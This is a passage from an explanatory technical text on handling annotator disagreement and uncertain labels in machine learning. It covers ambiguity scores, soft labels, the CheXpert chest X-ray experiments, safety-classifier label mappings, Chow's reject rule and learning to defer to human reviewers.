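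LegalBERT is old, and nobody appears to have repeated the comparison with current models. Related work suggests that dissent is still hard to predict. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (Zheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested ten recent models on the facts of 110 U.S. Supreme Court cases, each with one majority opinion and one dissent. Without any information about a judge, the models chose the majority's position 91% of the time, perhaps partly because their training data covered the rulings. The researchers then asked how a particular justice had decided, replacing the justice's name with a profile of their legal philosophy based on earlier opinions. The models got 83% of the majority positions right but only 41% of the dissents.

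Older models also tended to agree with one another. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025) found that, in appeals that had divided the judges, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 picked the winner only slightly more than half the time and agreed with each other more than with the court. A project that replaced its annotators with several such models could lose most of the dissent in its labels without noticing.

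A project that stores individual votes can still change how it uses them. Steging and Zbiegień (2025), in *Label Indeterminacy in AI & Law*, turned the votes of Strasbourg's seven-judge chambers into training labels in five ways, including averaging the votes, counting a violation if any judge found one, and keeping only unanimous cases. The choice of method changed the trained models' predictions. The results didn't show which method is best, because the models did about as well as chance under all five on the 34 cases from the court's highest formation that served as the standard.

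### One number for a split

With thousands of posts, nobody can read every dissent, so a project needs a way to find the most disputed ones. Klugmann and Kondermann (2025), in *Quantifying Ambiguity in Categorical Annotations*, propose a score between 0 and 1:

ambiguity = 1 − (sum of the squared label shares) / (share of annotators who gave a definite answer)

The label shares are shares of all annotators, but the sum leaves out "cannot decide". For Post 3 in the earlier example, where two annotators answered "threat", one "not" and two "cannot decide", the score is

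1 − (0.4² + 0.2²) / 0.6 = 0.67

The score is the chance that a randomly chosen annotator either can't decide or gives a different answer from a second annotator, chosen at random from those who gave a definite answer.

| | "Threat", "not", "cannot decide" | Ambiguity | Rescaled version | Estimate for the wider pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post 1 | 5, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.31 |
| Post 2 | 3, 2, 0 | 0.48 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
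| Post 3 | 2, 1, 2 | 0.67 | 0.93 | 0.63 |

All three posts had the same reference label, "threat", but their ambiguity scores differ. The order of Posts 2 and 3 depends on what counts as ambiguous. On a yes-or-no question, an even split scores 0.5, while a post that nobody can decide scores 1. Klugmann and Kondermann also offer a rescaled version in which both score 1, which makes Post 2 slightly more ambiguous than Post 3. The original might suit a project looking for gaps in its guidelines or evidence, and the rescaled version one looking for disputes.

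Five annotators can show that a post is disputed, but not how disputed it is. If 20% of a large pool of annotators would answer "not", five people picked at random will still all answer "threat" about a third of the time. Post 1 may have dissenters whom the project never asked. Five labels also can't reliably identify the majority view. If only 45% of the pool would answer "threat", most of the five annotators will still choose it 41% of the time.

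For the same reason, scores from small groups are too low on average, as Klugmann and Kondermann prove. If the pool is split 60 to 40, the true score is 0.48, but groups of five average 0.38. The last column of the table corrects for this by assuming that, before any labels arrive, every possible mix of answers is equally likely. The 0.31 for Post 1 depends heavily on that assumption, so it is better read as a warning against trusting the zero than as a measurement.

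Adding annotators would address the small sample but would not show why people disagree. The score treats annotators as interchangeable, so a three-to-two split scores 0.48 whether two people misread the post or two lawyers hold a view that a court might adopt. A project can use the score to decide which records to review first, but someone then has to read them to find the reasons for the split.

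### Predicting what each annotator would answer

Keeping labels under annotators' codes also lets researchers train a model to predict each person's answer, as Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran did in *Dealing with Disagreements* (2022). Their model had shared layers that processed the text and a separate output for each annotator. The outputs can be combined into a majority label, and their spread gives an estimate of how disputed a new post will be.

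Later systems more often give a large language model examples of an annotator's past labels and ask it to predict that person's next label. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) reports on Learning with Disagreements, a competition in which fifteen teams submitted predictions for up to four datasets. One task was to predict the spread of labels for each item, and the other was to predict individual annotators' labels. The table shows errors on the second task, including those of a baseline that always predicts the most frequent label. Lower is better, but figures can be compared only within a row.

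| What annotators judged | Annotators | Baseline error | Best system's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a reply was ironic, in nine languages | 506 | 0.316 | 0.289 |
| How sarcastic a reply was | 872 | 0.239 | 0.156 |
| Whether two questions meant the same | 4 | 0.362 | 0.080 |
| Whether one sentence followed from another | 4 | 0.345 | 0.124 |

The large improvements were on the two datasets with only four annotators, all of whom had labelled many items and written explanations. The best systems on these datasets used the explanations, which make prediction much easier if they concern the item being predicted. On the irony dataset, only the winning system beat the baseline by a statistically significant margin. Leonardelli and colleagues suspect that its large number of annotators made it harder.

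The winning system, Opt-ICL, gained a lot from examples of each annotator's earlier labels and almost nothing from demographic details such as age and gender, though some smaller models benefited from nationality and ethnicity. This suggests that storing a code that links each annotator's labels is more useful than collecting a demographic questionnaire. The three best systems also derived the distribution of labels from their predictions for individual annotators, so modelling annotators individually seems to help even when only the overall distribution is needed.

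Every annotator in the test data had also appeared in the training data, so the competition did not test whether models can predict the views of new annotators. None of the datasets was legal. The closest legal evidence is in *The Judge Variable* (Zambrano, 2025), which used 18,937 French appeal rulings on where children should live after their parents separate. Models trained on one judge's rulings did better than a general model trained on 20 to 100 times as many. The best scored 92.85% on F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, against 82.63% for the general model. Zambrano concludes that the judge's identity affects outcomes. That is plausible for a law that lists factors without ranking them, but the judges heard different cases, and local differences between families could account for part of the gap.

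A predicted dissent is useful for deciding which posts need more readers. It shouldn't be recorded as if a person had given it, because there is no annotator who has a reason for it and can be questioned about it.

### The case for keeping dissent, and three objections

Plank accepts that a single label makes sense when people largely agree, for example about whether a photograph contains a bird. For questions such as whether a comment is toxic, she thinks that several answers may be plausible and that choosing one discards information engineers need to train and test a model. She prefers "variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" implies that the two sides can't both be right. She also warns that dropping disputed cases wastes data and can make classifiers worse.

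*The Consensus Trap*, which reviews 346 papers, adds that dissent can disappear before anyone can record it. Workers in insecure jobs who fear losing pay give the answer the client seems to want. People who only check a machine's suggestions tend to confirm them, because disagreeing takes more effort. These are good arguments for collecting dissent, but neither work tests whether reading it helps people make better decisions.

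Much of the dissent may be error, as it was in the TREC appeals. But Xu and colleagues (2025) cite a study of two datasets in which people chose between chatbot answers. People disagreed on more than 30% of the examples, and fewer than a quarter of those disagreements were due to pure error. The contrast isn't surprising, because TREC's senior lawyers had written down what counted as responsive, whereas no guideline can determine which of two decent answers a person should prefer. Disagreements about threats probably fall somewhere in between.

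A project can sort errors from dissent by asking annotators to look again. For VariErr NLI, the sentence dataset in the competition, four annotators labeled 500 items and explained each label. All four then judged whether each of the 1,933 explanations was valid, including their own. If an annotator rejects her own explanation, the label was a mistake and the project can mark it as withdrawn. If she stands by it and a colleague who chose the other label finds it reasonable, the dissent is worth keeping. This takes a lot of time, so it makes sense to do it only for disputed cases.

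Although the law requires one outcome, the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg can bind the parties by nine votes to eight and publish the count. The Court of Justice of the European Union instead issues a single judgment without dissents, which protects its judges from pressure at home and makes its rulings look firmer. A company might similarly worry that an opposing lawyer will quote its annotators' doubts. That is a reason to limit access to the record, but if the company deletes the doubts, it can no longer find out which of its rules cause them.

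The objection about representation is harder to answer, because a record can hold only the dissent of the people the project hired. Van der Velden, Loecherbach and colleagues (2025) point out in *Whose truth is it anyway?* that annotators may agree only because they are alike. Five law graduates might all find the Tennessee girl's joke alarming, and the dataset would show no dissent, even though her classmates would have read it differently.

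The effect of annotators' backgrounds varies, however. Van der Velden and colleagues asked roughly 2,000 people each in the Netherlands and the United States what position a sentence attributed to a political party. They found practically no tendency to misread parties far from one's own views, although they had expected one. Vague wording mattered much more. When a sentence said only that a party wanted a policy to be "different", most people inferred a position that the words didn't state, and ideology had small effects that differed between the two countries. For text like this, clearer context might reduce disagreement more than a politically balanced team of annotators would.

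Xu and colleagues (2025) recommend defining the population whose views matter and recruiting quotas from it, as survey researchers do. This works better for "offensive" than for "responsive", because a poll can't establish what a document request covers. For "unlawful threat", a project can't recruit the man on the roof or anyone who knows what he was saying, but it could recruit some people who have received threats and some whose jokes have got them into trouble. Lawyers could then check that both groups apply the legal test.

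## Training a classifier on uncertain labels

Engineers training a yes-or-no classifier have to decide how to handle posts that annotators marked "uncertain". They can drop those posts, count them all as threats or all as harmless, relabel them with a first model, make "uncertain" a third category, or express the doubt as a soft label.

### What the algorithm does with the label

Training adjusts a model to reduce its loss, a number that measures how far its scores are from the labels. For a label y (1 for "threat", 0 for "not") and a score p, the usual loss is

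loss = −[y × ln p + (1 − y) × ln(1 − p)]

Suppose a half-trained model gives the river letter a score of 0.8. The loss is −ln 0.8 = 0.22 if the label is "threat", but −ln 0.2 = 1.61 if the label is "not", in which case training pushes the score down hard.

To drop uncertain cases, engineers multiply the loss by a mask m, which is 0 for an uncertain label and 1 for any other:

masked loss = −m × [y × ln p + (1 − y) × ln(1 − p)]

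Masking an uncertain label prevents the model from learning anything from that label. This is more useful than deleting the whole record when each case has several labels, because the model can still learn about fractures from an X-ray that is uncertain for pneumonia.

A soft label replaces y with a number q between 0 and 1:

soft-label loss = −[q × ln p + (1 − q) × ln(1 − p)]

If 60% of annotators called the letter a threat, the loss at a score of 0.8 is 0.6 × 0.22 + 0.4 × 1.61 = 0.78. The loss is lowest, at 0.67, when the score is 0.6, so training moves the score towards the annotators' split. The difference between the two losses, about 0.1, is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far a model's probabilities are from the annotators'.

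| Treatment of the "uncertain" letter | What the score moves towards | Loss at a score of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Drop it | nothing | 0 |
| Map it to "threat" | 1 | 0.22 |
| Map it to "not" | 0 | 1.61 |
| Relabel it with a first model, which scores it 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.64 |
| Soft label from a 60–40 split | 0.6 | 0.78 |

Adding "uncertain" as a third class requires a different model, one that outputs separate probabilities for "threat", "not" and "uncertain" that add up to 1. The loss for the letter is low if the model gives "uncertain" a high probability.

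### The CheXpert experiment

*CheXpert* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2019) compared most of these treatments on 224,316 chest radiographs from 65,240 patients at Stanford Hospital. A program with hand-written rules labeled the training images using only the summary of each radiologist's report, marking 14 findings as positive, negative or uncertain. For example, it marked "moderate bilateral effusions" as positive and "may represent mild interstitial pulmonary edema" as uncertain. It also marked "heart size is stable" as uncertain, because a heart of stable size can be enlarged or normal.

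For some findings, uncertain labels outnumbered positive ones. Consolidation, in which fluid or other material fills the lung's air spaces, was uncertain in 12.78% of the training examinations and positive in 6.78%. Pneumonia was uncertain in 8.34% and positive in 2.44%.

Irvin and colleagues measured each model by the area under the ROC curve, or AUC. AUC is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

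| Finding | Drop | All negative | All positive | Relabel | Third class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis (partly collapsed lung) | 0.818 | 0.811 | 0.858 | 0.833 | 0.821 |
| Consolidation | 0.938 | 0.932 | 0.899 | 0.939 | 0.937 |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 0.828 | 0.840 | 0.832 | 0.831 | 0.854 |

Counting doubtful cases as positive gave the best result for atelectasis and the worst for consolidation. The third class did best for enlarged hearts.

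These scores come from only 200 examinations, and their 95% confidence intervals overlap. For atelectasis, the interval runs from 0.806 to 0.910 for the all-positive model and from 0.759 to 0.877 for the model that dropped uncertain cases. Overlap doesn't rule out a real difference, because all the models scored the same patients. Irvin and colleagues used paired tests to compare the best and worst treatments of uncertain labels for each finding. The all-positive model beat the all-negative one for atelectasis (p = 0.03), and the model that made uncertainty a third class beat the one that dropped uncertain cases for enlarged hearts (p < 0.01). For consolidation, the difference was not significant. Choosing the best and worst of five treatments after seeing the scores makes the gap between them look more significant than it is.

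The reference labels for those 200 examinations came from three radiologists, who could answer "present", "uncertain likely", "uncertain unlikely" or "absent". Irvin and colleagues then counted "uncertain likely" as positive and "uncertain unlikely" as negative, and took the majority. The experiment therefore shows which treatment best predicts the answer radiologists lean towards, but not which model best recognises an image that nobody could settle, because the test had no such category.

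When Irvin and colleagues tested the model with "uncertain" as a third class, they discarded its "uncertain" output and rescaled the "positive" and "negative" outputs to sum to 1. The third class could therefore affect the results only through training. Outputs of 0.3 for "positive", 0.1 for "negative" and 0.6 for "uncertain" would give a final score of 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75, which looks fairly confident.

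### What the radiologists meant

Irvin and colleagues attribute the differences to how radiologists write. "Possible atelectasis" usually names the most likely finding, so treating it as positive works well. "Atelectasis versus consolidation" is also common, and the program marked both findings uncertain whenever it appeared. The radiologists who reviewed the images often decided that such patients had atelectasis and not consolidation, which was a reason to label the first finding positive and the second negative. Many uncertain heart cases were borderline, such as "minimal cardiac enlargement", and a model with a third class could learn what borderline hearts look like.

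These explanations came after the scores were known, so they need testing on other data. But they fit the reports, and they suggest asking what annotators meant by an uncertain label before choosing how to handle it in training.

| What "uncertain" meant | Example | Sensible treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Probably yes | "Possible atelectasis" | Positive, or a soft label well above 50% |
| A mild case | "Minimal cardiac enlargement" | A class of its own |
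| One of two categories | "Atelectasis versus consolidation" | A label that records the choice between them |
| A missing fact | "Heart size is stable" | Find the earlier X-ray, or mask the label |
| An unclear rule | The river letter | Hold it back until someone clarifies the rule, then relabel |
| A defensible disagreement | Two lawyers weigh fear and free speech differently | A soft label, with the individual labels kept |

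AI safety datasets contain a similar mixture. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) examines examples that divided annotators in two of them. In some, a dangerous question had a safe answer, and annotators disagreed even though the task was to label only the answer. In others, the policy was incomplete. For example, it did not say how to label a reply that refuses to give dangerous information but explains how to search for it. In a third group, annotators had different views about sexual content. A 50–50 soft label would suit the disagreements about sexual content, but in the first group it would teach the classifier to repeat annotators' mistakes about the instructions.

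### What happens when the hard cases disappear

Dropping uncertain cases can bias a model, even though it then learns only from labels that somebody was sure of. Irvin and colleagues liken it to complete-case deletion, in which statisticians remove every record with a missing value. Such deletion can bias the result unless the values are missing completely at random, and annotators don't choose "uncertain" at random.

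Suppose a project has 100 posts that predict harm without promising it. A senior lawyer with time to study them all would call 38 of them threats. The annotators give definite labels only to the 20 most blatant posts, calling 18 of them threats, and mark the other 80 "uncertain".

| Posts used for training | Number | Threats | Share that are threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, with the lawyer's labels | 100 | 38 | 38% |
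| Those left after dropping "uncertain" | 20 | 18 | 90% |
| Those left after dropping 80 at random | 20 | about 8 | about 38% |

Unless the model can detect from the wording what made those 20 posts blatant, it will learn that predictions of harm are nearly always threats. If it can, the bias is smaller, but the model still has to extrapolate to posts like the other 80 without any examples of them. The platform's users will keep writing both kinds. The bias reverses if annotators confidently dismiss jokes but mark anything worrying "uncertain", because dropping the uncertain labels then teaches the model that predictions of harm are not threats.

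A dataset can include a middle class and still exclude contested cases. *ReasoningShield* (2025) describes a classifier that checks the written reasoning of language models for harmful content. Its middle class, "potentially harmful", covers information that could help someone do harm but is less specific, complete, severe or usable than "harmful" material. The classifier's F1 score for this class is 82.4%, but the test set excludes every example for which all three annotators chose different levels. The score therefore measures how well the classifier recognises moderate harm, and is little evidence of how it handles content that people can't agree about.

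### Later work on chest X-rays

Pham, Le and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting chest X-rays via CNNs that exploit hierarchical disease dependencies*, trained new models on the CheXpert images. Dropping uncertain cases, counting them as negative and counting them as positive gave almost the same average AUC over five findings (0.863, 0.858 and 0.860). They then replaced each uncertain label with a random number, either between 0.55 and 0.85, which raised the average to 0.874, or between 0 and 0.3, which raised it to 0.871. Not labeling doubtful cases as certain apparently helped, and whether the numbers leaned positive or negative mattered little on average.

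The better way to treat doubtful cases still depended on the finding. Counting them as positive again did better than dropping them for atelectasis (0.800 against 0.768) and worse for consolidation (0.882 against 0.915). This is weaker confirmation than it looks, because Pham and colleagues tested on the same 200 examinations. They also concede that they chose the ranges for the random numbers by rule of thumb.

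A simple approach is to give every uncertain case a target of 0.5. *A two-step explainable approach for COVID-19 computer-aided diagnosis from chest x-ray images* (2021) reports that, compared with dropping uncertain cases, this method scored slightly higher on four of five findings and slightly lower on the fifth, enlarged heart. The method also balanced positive and negative cases, so the 0.5 target may not account for all of the improvement.

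Using the same target for all doubtful cases ignores the difference between "probable" and "cannot be excluded". Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical Expert Uncertainty Guided Generalized Label Smoothing for Medical Noisy Label Learning*, instead sorted the wording of reports into seven levels and gave each its own target.

| Level of confidence in the finding | Target |
|---|---|
| Definitely present | 1.125 |
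| Highly confident | 0.917 |
| Moderately confident | 0.709 |
| Ambiguous | 0.5 |

The three negative levels mirror the top three. Zhang and colleagues report that their system scored best of ten on 13 of 14 findings. The other systems differ in design as well as in their labels, but when Zhang and colleagues added the components of their own system separately, the graded targets helped most. The top target, 1.125, is too high to be a probability. With a target above 1, the loss falls without limit as the score approaches 1, so training rewards extreme confidence. A legal project that wanted calibrated scores would do better to cap its targets at 1 or a little below.

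AUC measures only ranking, so it may not reflect another benefit of uncertain labels. In *Learn to Be Uncertain*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2019) used models that make repeated, slightly different predictions for the same X-ray. When the training data included uncertain labels, these predictions varied more on uncertain test cases. That variation could help a hospital decide which images need a second look.

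### Soft labels from several annotators

A radiologist's "possible" has to be converted into a number, but a project with several annotators per case can use the split of their votes directly. Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, argue that if annotators disagree legitimately, the split is the correct target, not a noisy estimate of one true label. They trained small classifiers on either the majority label or the full split, with otherwise identical setups.

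| Task | Annotators per item | Accuracy, majority label | Accuracy, soft label | KL, majority label | KL, soft label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 100 | 51.8% | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.319 |
| How polite is this text? | 6.7 | 52.0% | 52.0% | 0.430 | 0.361 |
| What does this image show? | 50 | 78.5% | 78.1% | 0.596 | 0.406 |

Soft labels did not significantly reduce accuracy on any task and improved it on the sentence task. Singh and colleagues' figures show KL divergence falling by 13%, 16% and 32%, an average of about 20%, although they report the average as 32%. Some fall was to be expected, since soft-label training minimises it. It is more informative that the models became less sure on items that annotators disagreed on. On the sentence task, the correlation between the model's uncertainty and the annotators' rose from 0.13 to 0.28, which is still weak.

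Gains like these can also come from asking more people about each case, which corrects wrong labels and would improve a model even without soft ones. Pavlovic and colleagues separated the two effects in their 2026 study of handwritten digits and computer-generated ambiguous ones. For each image, they averaged about six people's answers, counting "yes" to a digit as 1 and "unsure" as one half. Someone who answered "yes" to 7 and "unsure" to 1 contributed two-thirds to 7 and one-third to 1. They trained three small networks on the original labels, on the new majority labels and on the soft labels, and tested them all against the new majority labels. The table gives the range of accuracy across the networks, in percentage points.

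| Images | Gain from new majority labels | Further gain from soft labels |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten, annotators agreed | −0.9 to +0.6 | +1.2 to +1.9 |
| Handwritten, annotators disagreed | −0.4 to +1.7 | +0.9 to +4.9 |
| Generated, annotators agreed | +9.0 to +14.8 | +4.0 to +7.1 |
| Generated, annotators disagreed | +0.7 to +4.4 | +4.4 to +6.3 |

Most of the gain on generated images that people agreed about came from correcting labels, because the computer had often labelled those images wrongly. Where people disagreed, soft labels usually contributed more than corrections did. Soft labels had an even larger effect on the models' probabilities. For the most capable network, KL divergence on disputed handwritten digits fell from 1.66 with majority labels to 0.67 with soft ones. The results were almost the same whether "unsure" counted as one half or as much as "yes".

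The generated images also show the risk of letting a model relabel data. Their original labels were probabilities from another model, and the label it rated most likely differed from the human majority's choice on about a third of the images. On the disputed images, the most capable network trained on the model's labels matched them 88% of the time but matched the human majority only 56% of the time. Testing it only against the model's labels would have missed this disagreement with people. Its confidence was also only weakly related to people's uncertainty. For one of the other networks, the correlation between its confidence and the share of annotators who were unsure was −0.72 when trained on human soft labels, −0.38 on majority labels and −0.10 on the model's labels.

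Pavlovic and colleagues caution against assuming that the results on digits carry over to medical images or language. Legal labeling differs even more from digit recognition, because it requires annotators to interpret rules.

### Setting a burden of proof in the training data

For a legal or moral category, mapping every "uncertain" label to one side sets a burden of proof, and often nobody tells the people who later use the classifier. *AEGIS* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2024) shows how much this can matter. Annotators labelled conversations with language models as safe, as unsafe in various ways, or as "Needs Caution" when the case was ambiguous. The researchers then trained the same model twice, counting "Needs Caution" as unsafe the first time and as safe the second.

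| Test set | F1 if "Needs Caution" counts as unsafe | F1 if it counts as safe |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation data | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| ToxicChat | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Ghosh and colleagues' own data | 0.85 | 0.76 |

A measure based only on how the models rank items differed by no more than 0.004 on any of the three sets. The mapping apparently had little effect on how well the models separated worse content from better, and mainly moved the line between "safe" and "unsafe".

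Under the guidelines for a later dataset, described in *Aegis2.0* (2025), annotators should choose "Needs Caution" when there isn't enough context to decide. In all the reported experiments, that label counts as safe. Missing context therefore always favours the writer, which is reasonable for a chatbot but risky for a service that looks for threats against schools.

Engineers can also keep the third class through training and leave the mapping to whoever uses the classifier. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a safety classifier that answers "safe", "controversial" or "unsafe". A strict setting treats "controversial" as unsafe, and a loose setting treats it as safe. On ToxicChat, a version without the third class scored 71.1 on F1, against 66.2 for the strict setting and 80.9 for the loose one. On the first Aegis data, the order reversed, with 86.1 for the version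 without the class, 90.9 for strict and 75.3 for loose. (Acting on a predicted third class differs from declining to answer when the score is middling, which is a separate design.)

The Qwen Team trained models on different mixtures of safe and unsafe examples and applied the "controversial" label where the models' predictions conflicted, not where people disagreed. The class therefore marks content near the models' decision boundary, which may not be the content that lawyers would dispute.

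Choosing a mapping by its test score is a problem in both experiments, because each test set already has a default for doubtful content and the mapping that shares that default scores best. In medicine, a later scan or operation can sometimes show which default was closer to the truth. But no later observation will show whether the river letter should count as a threat, so someone has to choose the default on legal grounds.

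A hidden default can also override one that somebody chose openly. Suppose a school considers a false accusation ten times as bad as a missed threat, so it calls the police only when the classifier scores a post above 91%. For one kind of post, 30% of the training labels are "threat", 5% are "not" and 65% are "uncertain".

| Treatment of "uncertain" | Score the model learns | Does the school call the police? |
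|---|---|---|
| Count as "threat" | 95% | yes |
| Drop | 86% | no |
| Count as "not" | 30% | no |

If the supplier counted uncertain posts as threats, the school will send police to a child over a kind of post that annotators firmly called a threat less than a third of the time, even though the school believes its threshold gives pupils the benefit of the doubt. The threshold protects pupils only if the school understands what the score means, so the supplier should state how it counted uncertain labels and, where possible, let the school change this. If the software accepts only two labels, the supplier can train one model that counts uncertain posts as threats and another that counts them as non-threats, then give the school the posts on which the models disagree, since those posts are classified differently only because of how each model counted uncertain labels.

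## Reject options and deferral to people

A trained classifier with a single threshold labels every new post "threat" or "not", however engineers handled uncertain labels in training. A reject option adds a range of scores for which the classifier gives no answer. Someone still has to deal with those posts, so systems with a reject option usually defer them to a person.

### Chow's rule

In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), C. K. Chow worked out when a classifier should decline to answer. His rule assigns a penalty to each kind of mistake and to declining. For each case, the classifier picks the answer with the lowest expected penalty, but declines if that penalty is higher than the one for declining.

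Suppose a missed threat costs a platform 10 units, a false accusation costs 2, and a human review costs 0.5. If p is the probability that a post is a threat, the expected costs are

"not": 10p  
"threat": 2(1 − p)  
review: 0.5

Answering "not" has a lower expected loss than review when 10p < 0.5, or when p is below 0.05. Answering "threat" has a lower expected loss than review when 2(1 − p) < 0.5, or when p is above 0.75. Items with p between 0.05 and 0.75 go to a person.

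| Probability of a threat | Cost of "not" | Cost of "threat" | Cost of review | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.20 | 1.96 | 0.50 | "not" |
| 10% | 1.00 | 1.80 | 0.50 | review |
| 40% | 4.00 | 1.20 | 0.50 | review |
| 90% | 9.00 | 0.20 | 0.50 | "threat" |

The range is lopsided because the mistakes have different costs. A post that is 90% likely to be harmless still needs human review, while one that is 80% likely to be a threat doesn't. Without reviewers, the platform would use a single threshold of 2 / (2 + 10), or about 0.17, from the formula for standards of proof. Either answer has an expected cost of 1.67 at that threshold, so no post would be worth reviewing if a review cost more than that.

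If every mistake has a loss of 1 and declining has a loss of c, the classifier declines whenever its highest probability is below 1 − c. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) describes this common single-threshold rule. The rule suits threats badly because it treats "90% likely to be harmless" and "90% likely to be a threat" as equally safe to act on.

Chow's rule also needs accurate probabilities. If a tenth of the posts that score 0.03 are threats, the expected loss from clearing each one is 1.0 rather than 0.3, which is more than the loss from sending it to review. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that the rule doesn't give the best results when the estimated probabilities are wrong, and proposes a separate reject threshold for each class. Its tests used remote-sensing images.

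The figures above assume that reviewers never make mistakes. Suppose they miss 10% of threats and wrongly flag 5% of harmless posts. A review then costs

0.5 + 10 × 0.1 × p + 2 × 0.05 × (1 − p) = 0.6 + 0.9p

and the range for review shrinks to between about 0.07 and 0.48. The platform would now label a post that scores 0.6 a threat without anyone reading it, because a review costs 1.14 once the reviewers' mistakes are added to its price, while the risk of a false accusation by the software costs only 0.8. Many people would find that result unacceptable, which suggests that 2 is too low a cost for an accusation that no person has checked. A platform can give such an accusation a cost of its own.

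### Coverage against error

A classifier that declines to label posts more often usually makes fewer mistakes on the ones it does label. In an invented batch of 1,000 posts with well-calibrated scores, the threats are spread as follows.

| Score | Posts | Real threats |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | 700 | 7 |
| 0.05 to 0.17 | 80 | 8 |
| 0.17 to 0.75 | 120 | 48 |
| Above 0.75 | 100 | 90 |

The platform can choose which of these posts the classifier labels. The next table uses the same costs as before and assumes that reviewers are always right.

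| Posts the classifier answers | Coverage | Missed threats | False accusations | Error rate on answered posts | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 15 | 82 | 9.7% | 314 |
| Below 0.05 and above 0.75 | 80% | 7 | 10 | 2.1% | 190 |
| Below 0.05 only | 70% | 7 | 0 | 1.0% | 220 |
| None | 0% | 0 | 0 | none | 500 |

Engineers plot such error rates against the share of declined cases as an error-reject curve. The lowest error rate isn't the cheapest choice here, because reviewing the 100 highest-scoring posts costs 50 units and prevents only 20 units of harm. The table also shows why an error rate means little without coverage. A supplier could advertise 1% instead of 9.7% without improving the model at all. (Whether a declined case should itself count as an error is a question for scoring.)

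Ghesu, Georgescu and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying and Leveraging Classification Uncertainty for Chest Radiograph Assessment*, tested a system that classifies chest X-rays and gives a separate estimate of its uncertainty with each probability. Setting aside the most uncertain images, fewer than 25% of the total, raised the AUC by 8%, to 0.91.

### Unclear posts and unfamiliar posts

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two reasons for a model to decline to make a prediction. Ambiguity rejection applies when the model can't determine the right answer from the information it has. Threats and harmless posts may look identical without the rest of the conversation, or the model may be too simple to separate them. More training examples of the same kind won't help in either case. Novelty rejection applies when a case is unlike anything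 in the training data, such as a post written in new slang or disguised to fool the filter.

A middling score is a reasonable sign that a post is ambiguous, but novel posts don't reliably get one. If a gang starts using a harmless-looking emoji for a gun, the classifier may score its threats at 0.01, and Chow's rule will accept the prediction that they are harmless. To catch such posts, engineers can first run them through a separate filter that measures how far each one is from the training examples. Hendrickx and colleagues point out that such a filter works with any classifier but can't learn from the classifier's mistakes, so it usually handles only novelty. A rejector that uses the classifier's own output can detect ambiguity, but how well it does so depends on how accurately that output reflects the classifier's confidence.

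The two kinds of rejection also call for different follow-up. A person who can open the full thread may resolve an ambiguous post. For unfamiliar posts, the project needs someone who knows the slang, and then enough new labels to retrain the model. Dropping every post labeled "uncertain" from the training data can make similar posts unfamiliar to the model.

### "Uncertain", unsure and disputed

A predicted "uncertain" class, low model confidence and predicted disagreement among people can differ, though engineers sometimes treat them as the same signal. In a hypothetical example, engineers train a classifier on the majority label for each post, with "threat", "not" and "uncertain" as the three possible outputs.

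| Kind of post | Probability of "uncertain" | Highest probability | What five annotators would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A prediction of harm, like the river letter | 95% | 95%, for "uncertain" | All five choose "uncertain", because the guidelines don't cover it |
| A threat in last month's slang | 5% | 50%, for "threat" | All five know the slang and choose "threat" |
| A joke about shooting a referee | 1% | 97%, for "threat" | Three choose "threat" and two choose "not", all of them sure |

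The classifier predicts with high confidence that annotators would call the river letter uncertain. Its confidence is low on the slang, although people are sure about it. The referee joke is the most troubling case. Annotators split three to two on such jokes nearly every time, so the majority label is nearly always "threat", and the classifier learns to predict it with high confidence. A reject option based on confidence will therefore never send these posts to a person.

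Each signal requires different annotation records. To predict an "uncertain" class, engineers need labels from annotators who had that option and knew what it meant, preferably with a reason code for each "uncertain" label. To check the model's confidence, they need reference labels for cases outside the training set, but they don't need to know who gave them. To predict disagreement, they need each annotator's own label.

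The signals do overlap in some data. When Ghesu and colleagues compared their system with several human readers, its uncertainty indicated where the readers made errors. But the right response still depends on the item, so the river letter should go to whoever writes the guidelines, the slang to a moderator who can read it, and the joke to more than one person.

### Learning to defer

Chow's rule assigns the same penalty to every referral, whoever receives it. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2018) proposed learning to defer, a method that trains a system to work with a particular decision-maker. According to *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026), that work showed that accounting for a person's strengths and biases can make the combined decisions of person and system more accurate and fairer than a fixed rule for declining.

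The system has a classifier and a router, which decides who answers. Its loss on one case is

loss = (1 − r) × [classifier is wrong] + r × [person is wrong]

Here r is 1 if the router defers and 0 if it doesn't, and each bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The loss is lowest when the router defers every case where the person's chance of being right is at least as high as the classifier's highest probability. Suppose the classifier is 70% sure about two posts, one with football banter and one with gaming slang, and a moderator is right 90% of the time about football banter but 60% of the time about gaming slang. The router should send her the football post and leave the gaming post to the classifier, while a confidence threshold would treat both alike.

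Algorithms can't minimise this loss directly, because it jumps between 0 and 1. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, replaced it with a smooth one by treating "defer" as an extra label:

loss = −ln(probability of the true label) − [person is right] × ln(probability of "defer")

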